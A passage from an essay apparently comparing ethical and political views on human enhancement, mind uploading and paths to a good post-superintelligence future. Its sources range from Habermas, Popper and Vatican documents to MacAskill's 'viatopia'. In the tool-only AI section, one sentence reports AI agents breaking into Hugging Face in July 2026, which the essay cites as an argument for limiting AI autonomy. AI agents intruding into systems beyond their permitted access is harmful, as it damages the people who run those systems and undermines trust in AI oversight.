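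The argument is also about what is good for the person concerned. Someone who has few attachments, or who has always wanted to understand things no human can, has less to lose and more to gain.

### Human nature and dignity as limits

Other critics think that enhancement could be wrong even if it was good for the person who had it. Their arguments share a structure:

1. Some feature of human beings is the basis of their dignity or equal standing.
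2. Radical enhancement or uploading would damage that feature or show contempt for it.
3. Benefits to individuals don't justify doing so.

They disagree about what the feature is. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001) that it is a person's ability to see herself as the author of her own life. He was writing about parents who choose their children's genes. A daughter can argue with her upbringing but not with a genome her parents designed, and parents who design a child don't relate to her as equals. Habermas would allow gene therapy for serious disease, because we can safely assume that the child would have consented.

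Habermas's objection is strong against parents who want a violinist, but weak against those who want a child with a better immune system, which would help in almost any life the child chose. It hardly applies to adults who choose to enhance themselves, but it applies well to uploads. An employer who edited a copy of a lawyer so that she only wanted to think about contracts would be doing what Habermas feared, and the copy could remember being different.

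Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, is more worried about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that people deserve equal respect because of something they all share, whatever their class, looks or talents. He calls this "Factor X" and identifies it with the way abilities such as reason and moral choice combine with human emotions, rather than with any single ability. If some people altered that combination and others didn't, he fears the two groups would no longer have a common basis for equal rights.

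However, people already differ greatly in intelligence and strength, and we don't give cleverer people more votes. If equal rights can survive those differences, they could in principle survive larger ones. Fukuyama's fear is more plausible as a political forecast. A group that was much more capable than everyone else, and no longer needed their help, might stop respecting them regardless of the philosophical arguments.

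The Vatican bases dignity on the whole embodied person. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, describes body and soul as a single nature, so the body is not a container for the real person. It accuses two groups of treating the body as an obstacle: transhumanists, who want to overcome human biological limits, and posthumanists, who expect people to change until they are no longer truly human. It also rejects the functionalist view of the mind, on which the case for conscious uploads largely depends. If *Antiqua et Nova* is right, an emulation might reproduce everything a person's mind does and still not be that person.

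The International Theological Commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* in 2026 with Pope Leo XIV's approval. The study makes two main complaints about the transhumanist attitude to human beings. The first is that transhumanists start from dissatisfaction with the human condition, which the theologians consider closer to resentment than to a wish for progress. The second is that transhumanists seem to accept people only on condition that they become more perfect, which raises the question of whether people as they are now still have a right to exist.

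Leo then made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he signed it on 15 May and the Vatican released it ten days later, with a warning that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel. Fernandez (2026), the cardinal who presented it, quotes the encyclical's conclusion that humanity, "magnificent and wounded", must not be "replaced or surpassed". He presents people such as Mother Teresa and Marie Curie, and the everyday sacrifices of parents and nurses, as a contrast to the posthumanist wish to replace humanity.

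The charge of resentment is too broad. Someone can want a better memory, just as they might want glasses, and still be content to be human. The Vatican's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* also describes dignity as a gift from God that nobody can earn or lose, so an enhanced person must still have it. The objection can therefore only be that some kinds of enhancement fail to respect dignity, not that they destroy it. This is a reasonable position, but it requires a judgement about each kind. The document's general test, a balance between what is technically possible and "what is humanly sensible", leaves most of the hard cases open.

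### The reversal test

Defenders of enhancement suspect that many of these objections come from status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it already exists. Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a test for this bias in *The Reversal Test*. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, such as intelligence, they have to explain why the present level is the best one, or very close to it. Most quantities could take many values, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present one were the best.

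LessWrong's *Reversal test* applies this to lifespan. A critic who says that lives of 150 years would be tedious and that the old would never give up power should consider whether it would be better if everyone died at 50. That would remove old politicians from power, but hardly anybody would want it. So the critic has to explain why the drawbacks of a long life begin to outweigh its benefits at roughly the age when people now die. This is difficult, because people could have made the same arguments against living longer when life expectancy was about 40.

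Bostrom and Ord add a second version for people who think they have an explanation. Adapted to lifespan, it might go like this. A pollutant is about to shorten everyone's life by 20 years, and doctors find a treatment that permanently adds 20 years. Almost everyone would accept the treatment. Decades later the pollutant disappears, so people can expect to live 20 years longer than they did before the pollutant. If longer lives are bad, we should want to undo the treatment, and few people would.

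These are strong arguments against the view that our present lifespan is ideal, but they don't show that living 1,400 years would be good. The best lifespan might be 95 years, or it might differ from person to person. Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo is often justified, for instance because change is risky or costly. Clarke (2016) argues that they overlook another way critics can meet the challenge, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think.

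The test works less well against the other objections. A critic of deep redundancy can want a shorter working week and still believe that a life in which nothing needs doing would be worse, so she doesn't have to think that life now demands exactly the right amount of effort.

Agar has a good explanation of why people's present abilities are special. People formed their friendships and ambitions with those abilities, so a large increase or decrease in them would cut people off from what they love. Severe memory loss also does this, and it is clearly bad. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar attitude to valuable things in general, arguing that we have reason to keep a good thing instead of replacing it with a slightly better one. This attitude isn't a bias, but it is hard to accept as a reason to let people die of old age.

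The reversal test mostly doesn't apply to claims about dignity, because they don't concern a quantity. Habermas's view that parents shouldn't design their children doesn't imply that there is an ideal amount of design, so there is nothing to reverse.

### Ageing, disease and free choice

Another common reply is that ageing and disease have no value in themselves. Arthritis doesn't make anyone's life more meaningful, and it isn't good just because it's natural. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines an advanced civilisation that arrives on Earth and decides that the most important thing is to preserve the ecosystem in its natural splendour, predators included. We would not be grateful for that decision, because it would leave us to suffer.

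This reply refutes the view that we should accept illness because it is natural, but most of the critics discussed here don't hold that view. Habermas allows therapy, and Agar welcomes enhancement within the human range. The Vatican supports medical progress, and *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* praises early diagnosis and better public health. The Church objects to making escape from the body the goal, but not to eternal life itself, which it promises to believers as a gift from God.

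The theologians treat dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and argue that a disability can become part of who a person is and can lead to wisdom. Many disabled people would agree about their own lives. But their experience doesn't show that vulnerability is good for everyone, and a person who has gained wisdom from an illness can want a cure for other people without contradiction. Such experience is better evidence for letting people refuse a cure than for withholding one.

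A free society could let people who want to become posthuman do so and let others stay as they are. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban enhancement because of Agar's argument, since adults make other choices that change what they care about, such as having children or joining a religious order. But it doesn't refute Agar, who is trying to show people which choice would be wise.

Free choice does not answer Habermas's objection, which concerns the child, who doesn't get to choose. It only partly answers Fukuyama's, because one group's decision to enhance itself can change everyone else's standing, and people may feel pressure to follow. It also has a limited effect on the loss of purpose. Anyone could refuse AI help and grow their own food, but they would know that a better meal was available whenever they got tired of farming. Our ancestors farmed because they would otherwise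 have starved, and refusing AI help would not recreate that necessity.

### How people judge mind uploading

*What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018), by the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, reports four studies in which people read a short story about a scientist who transfers his mind into a computer, and then morally judged what he had done. People who cared more about purity, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. Those who knew more science fiction or feared death more were more approving.

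The group later surveyed 1,007 people for *Would You Exchange Your Soul for Immortality?* (2023). Those who believed in an afterlife, or who felt more strongly that their existence mattered, were less likely to approve of uploading. This makes sense if uploading appeals to people partly because it offers what religion offers others. In another paper from 2021, the group found that Machiavellian people, who are more willing to manipulate others, approved of uploading more.

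These are correlations, so they don't show that disgust causes people to condemn uploading or that fear of death causes them to support it. Something else, such as a generally conservative outlook, could explain both correlations. The studies measure moral approval, which is different from wanting to upload or believing that the scientist survived. Unlike the polls on AI development, they aren't designed to measure how many people are for or against.

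Disgust may distort the judgement of people who raise dignity objections, and fear of death might equally distort the judgement of people who approve. Both possibilities are reasons to check the arguments on each side more carefully. But Habermas's argument about children would be just as good or bad if everyone who accepted it were easily disgusted, so the results about disgust don't prove that the dignity objections are only squeamishness, as some enthusiasts may think.

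## Gradual visions of progress

Critics of both fast routes often say they want gradual change, but "gradual" can mean at least three things. It can mean slow change, as when Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread. It can mean small steps that people can reverse if the results are bad. Or it can mean that society keeps improving without heading for any fixed final state.

A change can be gradual in one of these ways and not in the others. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, which was very fast, but each vaccine was a single product that they could have withdrawn. A government that spent a century moving everybody into identical planned towns would be building a utopia slowly. Rebuilding a whole society would take generations, since large plans are usually slow. Alexander (2024), in *The Open Society as an Enemy*, gives the example of London's Elizabeth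 Line, a 42-kilometre railway based on ideas from 1919, which Parliament approved in 2008 and which opened in 2022.

Small steps aren't always reversible, either. A company can publish a trained AI model in an afternoon, but nobody can take it back once others have copied it. Many reversible choices can also add up to a change that is very hard to reverse. A family can sell its car, but a city that has spread out over fifty years because everybody drives can't easily shrink. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would happen in much the same way.

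### Piecemeal engineering

Karl Popper wrote his main political works while Europe was falling to fascism. He opposed what he called utopian engineering, which means rebuilding a whole society according to a blueprint. A piecemeal engineer changes one institution at a time, such as unemployment insurance or the courts, and adjusts it when the results differ from what she expected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his reasons, which amount to this argument:

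1. Societies are so complicated that every reform has effects nobody foresaw.
2. Reformers therefore have to learn by comparing results with expectations and correcting their mistakes.
3. If they change many institutions at once, they can't tell which change caused which result.
4. Planners who remake a whole society need great power, and authoritarian governments silence the critics who could tell them what is going wrong.
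5. A plan on that scale therefore destroys the means of learning from its own mistakes.

Suppose a government changes ten institutions in one year and unemployment rises. Any of 1,023 combinations of those changes (2^10 − 1) could have caused that single result. If each reform takes two years to show its effects, testing all ten in turn takes 20 years. But ten similar cities could each test a different reform at the same time, which would take two years. So piecemeal reform can be fast, although each test has to last until the effects appear.

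That limit matters for AI. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Eth and Davidson estimate, the software will be about 16 times as efficient at the end of a two-year trial of a new AI law as at the start, so the results might already be out of date. Popper's argument probably implies that governments should then slow the technology down until they can learn from their mistakes in time.

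The Soviet Union is the standard evidence for Popper's view. Alexander describes how officials planned coffin production from predicted deaths. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins and only 800 people died, workers still had to make all 1,000. Planners also judged success by the amount of raw material used, so sofas got bigger and chandeliers became dangerously heavy. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal at the time of writing. If he could misjudge such a large case, other people will find the distinction hard to apply too. Cornelissen (2014) argues in *Politics between philosophy and polemics* that the distinction is difficult to maintain even in theory, because Popper's scientific method helps people choose means but not ends.

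In his 1948 essay *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argues that science can't settle which ideal society is best, so people with rival ideals end up like followers of rival religions. Ideals also change over the generations that a utopia takes to build, and the planners then have to suppress the new ideas or admit that the earlier sacrifices were for nothing. He recommends fighting concrete evils such as poverty and disease, because people can agree about these even when they disagree about the ideal society.

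He still supported ambitious reforms, such as a minimum income for everybody, and saw no reason why an international police force couldn't succeed. He also wrote that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones, which counts against both making sick people wait decades for a cure and risking their lives for a future paradise.

The main difficulty with piecemeal reform is that some problems are linked. Suppose hospitals get a new diagnostic AI, and a health system that now scores 100 could make two changes:

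| Reform | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Train doctors to use the AI, but leave them liable for its mistakes | 97 |
| Remove the liability, but don't train the doctors | 94 |
| Do both | 120 |

With these invented scores, a reformer who tested one change at a time would reject both and miss the best result. Alexander compares this to climbing a hill by always walking uphill, which takes you to the nearest hilltop but not necessarily the highest. He accepts that nobody can redesign a whole society, but thinks governments can redesign a group of linked institutions together, as Franklin Roosevelt did with the New Deal and Clement Attlee in Britain after the Second World War. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* similarly argues that the flaws in American health care came from decades of piecemeal reform.

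A defender of Popper can reply that reformers who make things worse at first need some reason to believe that things will end up better than before. Roosevelt and Attlee also faced elections and a free press, so they remained open to the criticism that Popper considered essential. His argument is therefore strong against plans whose makers silence critics, but much weaker against ambitious reforms that voters can stop.

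### Protopia

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "protopia" for a society that gets slightly better each year and has no final state. He thinks new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, and that civilisation comes from a small surplus of good building up over time. An improvement of 1% a year makes things about 2.7 times as good after a century (1.01^100). Making the same progress in a decade would require an improvement of about 10.5% a year. At that rate, the society would still have no final state, but its yearly improvements would no longer be slight.

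But life can get better every year while society heads for disaster. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so a society that only compared each year with the last wouldn't notice the problem until late. Protopians can answer that "better" should include people's power to change course as well as their income. This is a good answer, but it requires them to think about where society is going, which protopia was supposed to avoid.

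### Defence first

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin wants to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without putting one authority in charge, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software.

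The idea depends on the order in which inventions arrive. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that the danger from missiles depends on whether an effective shield comes before or after many countries have them. Suppose a small group could build a deadly virus in four years, and a good defence would take six:

| Policy | Virus possible after | Defence ready after | Time without a defence |
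|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| AI doubles the speed of all research | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| AI triples the speed of defensive research only | 4 years | 2 years | none |

Speeding up everything shortens the dangerous period, but in this example only the selective policy removes it.

Speeding up defence alone is often hard. An AI that finds security holes for programmers to repair can find the same holes for criminals. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Nielsen also considers cheap weapons that no defence could stop, and thinks some kinds of self-replicating machine might plausibly be examples. The only protection against such a weapon would be to suppress the research that leads to it.

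Buterin has since said he could support a temporary worldwide cut in the computing power available for AI if other measures weren't enough. That is a sensible backup, but it needs a lot of central coordination, which d/acc otherwise tries to avoid. Defence-first research is worth doing even if people reject the rest of the programme, but it can't be the whole plan if some weapons have no defence.

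### Powerful tools without autonomous superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that most of the danger from AI comes from combining high intelligence, the generality to do many kinds of task, and the autonomy to act without supervision. He would prohibit systems that have all three at a high level. Developers could still build tools that lack at least one, such as an AI that predicts protein shapes but can't pursue goals of its own. He would enforce this with strict legal liability and limits on computing power.

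The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, has published scenarios for 2035 that describe a world of tool AI and a world shaped by d/acc. Scenarios like these show that people can picture a good future without superintelligence, but they are not evidence that countries would choose it.

Competition is the biggest obstacle. Customers often prefer a system that finishes the job to one that only advises them, and programmers can turn a capable model into an agent by connecting it to other software. A country that didn't allow such agents might also fall behind. If its economy grew by 5% a year and a rival economy of the same size grew by 10%, the rival's would be about 1.6 times as large after ten years and four times as large after thirty.

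Supporters of the proposal can reply that the largest AI systems need huge data centres, which governments can find and inspect, so a few countries could agree on limits and check each other's compliance. They can also point to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 as a reason for companies themselves to want limits on autonomy. These replies make an agreement plausible while advanced AI needs a lot of hardware, but they become less convincing as software gets more efficient, because a smaller data centre could then do the same work.

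### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only then make irreversible choices such as settling other star systems. *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021) reports that Ord suggests this reflection might take centuries or more, while MacAskill has suggested it could perhaps take a million years.

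If civilisation could last a billion years, a reflection of 10,000 years would use up only 0.001% of that time, so even a tiny improvement in what people decided would make up for the delay. But those who died while the debate went on would not benefit. One participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, doubts that people would fund treatments for Alzheimer's disease but accept a ban on living past 120 until philosophers had agreed about it.

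Hanson's own objection is that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take far more control than preventing nuclear war, because most such change comes from many local choices that happen to point the same way. He thinks an authority with that much control would deserve the name "world government". People would get used to a static world and might come to think it was the right kind of world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

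The usual reply is that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse and prohibit only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another participant answers that almost nothing except extinction is impossible to reverse if people are willing to do whatever it takes. The proposed rule would therefore allow nearly everything, while a stricter one would need the authority that Hanson fears. The best version is probably a short list of prohibited acts, such as sending out self-copying spacecraft. Governments could enforce such a list without controlling ordinary life.

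*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that restricting physical progress during a long pause could also weaken people's rationality and their ability to make moral progress. But *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are currently too bad at philosophy and long-term strategy to build extremely powerful technology, and need a long process to fix this. Both could be true, in which case people would need time to improve but could also waste it.

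MacAskill now thinks the reflection might not need to last very long, because so much machine thinking would be available. If AI could work through 10,000 years of arguments in ten years, the debate would fit into a person's lifetime. But people would still have to understand and accept the conclusions at human speed.

### Viatopia

MacAskill's more recent proposal includes the long reflection as a special case. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (January 2026), he complains that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has described a good society for it to lead to. A viatopia is a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a "near-best future", even if nobody can yet say what that future would look like. He compares society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows a good education will keep her options open. People lost in the wilderness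 can likewise agree to climb to higher ground before they know which way to go.

The essay's newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, includes a more precise definition. Let V be the value of the best feasible outcome, which MacAskill places at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go from here. A society is a viatopia if

expected value of its future ≥ 0.5 × V

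An outcome here means the whole history of a society, so someone who thinks a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything afterwards can value the outcome accordingly. If a near-best future has a value of 1, a viatopia needs an expected value of at least 0.5. When the only alternative is extinction, valued at 0, that requires at least a 50% chance of the near-best future. When the alternative is as bad as the near-best future is good (−1), it requires at least a 75% chance, because 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A society that was certain to stay safe, rich and mediocre, at a value of 0.1, would not be a viatopia, so the definition is much more demanding than one would expect from the comparison with a good education.

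MacAskill rejects utopianism because people have been bad at imagining utopias. Since Plato's *Republic*, writers have described supposedly perfect societies that look horrible to later readers. He sees no reason to think we are the first generation to get it right, so our descendants would probably dislike any utopia we designed now.

His argument against piecemeal reform is more original:

1. During the transition to superintelligence, many huge problems will arrive at once.
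2. People will have to decide which to deal with first, and whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.
3. A method that only says to solve urgent problems one by one can't settle this, or will favour quick gains over humanity's long-term future.
4. So people need some idea of where society should be going.

The third step is a little unfair to Popper, who did have a rule for setting priorities, which was to deal with the worst misery first. The rule works well for hunger or disease, which people can already see, but less well for a permanent dictatorship that might begin in ten years. Popper did worry about nuclear weapons destroying civilisation, so he could count a future danger as a concrete evil. But to compare that danger with today's diseases, he would need a view about how much the long-term future matters, and MacAskill is right that piecemeal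 engineering doesn't supply one.

MacAskill then asks what would help a society whatever it was aiming for. He borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's provisional list for a whole society is:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological ability
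- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- very low risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help a society choose well. It should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments tend to win. Its decisions should help people achieve what they value, and its institutions should be hard to overturn.

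Hardly anyone would object to the things on the list, but it is hard to choose between them when they conflict. Faster AI might bring abundance sooner but raise the risk of catastrophe. Institutions that are hard to overturn also close off some futures. One reader of the newsletter objected that there is no "we" to make these choices, since people can't agree on anything important, and that expecting a consensus is itself utopian.

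MacAskill can reply that the essay only introduces the concept and that he plans to describe viatopia more concretely in later ones. His definition also offers a way to compare policies, at least in principle. Suppose people believed these invented probabilities:

| Policy | Near-best future (value 1) | Mediocre future (value 0.1) | Extinction (value 0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up AI | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.35 |
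| Slow down and prepare | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.54 |

Slowing down, but not speeding up, would then lead to a viatopia. But somebody who expected a long pause to end in a world dictatorship would fill in the table differently and reach the opposite answer. The concept of viatopia is useful for identifying what to argue about, but it doesn't settle whether to slow down or speed up.

Gradual progress also needs cooperation between countries. *Viatopia and Buy-In* (Arel, 2025) suggests slowing dangerous uses of AI while speeding up others, such as health and education. Arel concedes that a country doing this alone might become uncompetitive. He hopes AI could help negotiators find treaties acceptable to everyone. This would help if governments had merely overlooked such a treaty, but not if one of them expected to win the AI race.

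### A working emulation in 2035

Suppose that in 2035 AI researchers produce a working human emulation by scanning a dying volunteer's brain, a process that destroys the brain. The emulation behaves like the volunteer, forms new memories and asks to go on living. It needs 20,000 chips and runs at about human speed. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 an hour, running it for a year would cost about $350 million. Anyone with the file and enough chips could make another copy.

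Most of the writers above have not discussed a case like this in detail, so the answers here are inferences from their principles:

| Vision | Permit | Delay | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecemeal engineering | a small trial with dying volunteers | wider use, until the trial has revealed the defects | a plan to move everyone into computers |
| Protopia | any use that leaves people a little better off | nothing in principle | nothing in principle |
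| d/acc | research on secure hardware and on detecting abuse | copying, until the protections work | one company or government controlling every upload |
| Tool-only AI | perhaps a few uploads with human abilities | general use | superhuman uploads |
| Long reflection | a few uploads that take part in the debate | mass copying and the editing of values | sending uploads to settle space before the debate ends |
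| Viatopia | a few uploads with full legal rights | mass copying, until there are laws on votes and property | anything that gives one group lasting control |

Popper's method is hard to apply here because the trial would create people. A government can cancel a failed insurance scheme, but it can't cancel an upload who wants to live. The trial would also have to be fairly large. If one emulation in ten had a serious hidden defect, a trial of ten would show no defects about 35% of the time (0.9^10). With 30, the chance would fall to about 4%, but running them for a year would cost about $10.5 billion. A careful reformer would probably start by uploading two or three people who were about to die anyway, and guarantee in advance to keep the uploads running.

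Protopia is the least helpful. Its supporters could judge the first upload by whether life improved for the volunteer and those around her. But each further copy might also look like a small improvement, until millions of copies had pushed everyone's wages down to the cost of hardware, as Hanson predicts.

The price of uploads is a problem for d/acc because only governments and very large companies could afford one in 2035, so control would be highly centralised whatever anyone intended. Cheaper hardware would spread control more widely but also make stolen copies easier to hide. Buterin's principles therefore favour developing the protections while uploads are still expensive.

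Supporters of the tool-only proposal have to decide whether it covers uploads. An upload is intelligent, general and autonomous, so a ban on systems with all three properties might accidentally include even an upload no more capable than the original volunteer. A commenter on *Wei Dai's Shortform* who wants to ban AGI for a very long time makes a possible exception for mind uploads, because they continue a human being. This exception seems right for an upload with ordinary human abilities, but it would be much harder to justify for one that engineers had made a thousand times faster or far more intelligent. Companies also couldn't satisfy the rule by treating an upload as a tool, because that would be slavery if the upload is conscious.

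Supporters of the long reflection and of viatopia would probably agree about the first upload but disagree about what should follow. Under the strict version of the long reflection, humanity would settle what it values before allowing mass copying. Under MacAskill's newer view, mass copying could start sooner, once institutions could handle it. For example, if every copy could vote, a rich person could win elections by copying himself, so a viatopia would need a rule about this before copying became cheap.

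All of these delays work only if someone can enforce them. In 2035 that would be easier than Hanson's objection suggests, because an upload that needs 20,000 chips is hard to hide. If the number of chips needed halved every two years, it would fall to 50 after about 17 years, so inspectors would probably lose this advantage in the early 2050s. A delay of ten or fifteen years would therefore be practical, but one of several centuries would need the kind of authority Hanson describes.

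Countries would also face little competitive pressure to run uploads at first. A country that ran 1,000 uploads would spend $350 billion a year for the work of 1,000 people, so its rivals would lose little by waiting. They would face competition mainly from AI, which could do most of the same work for much less.
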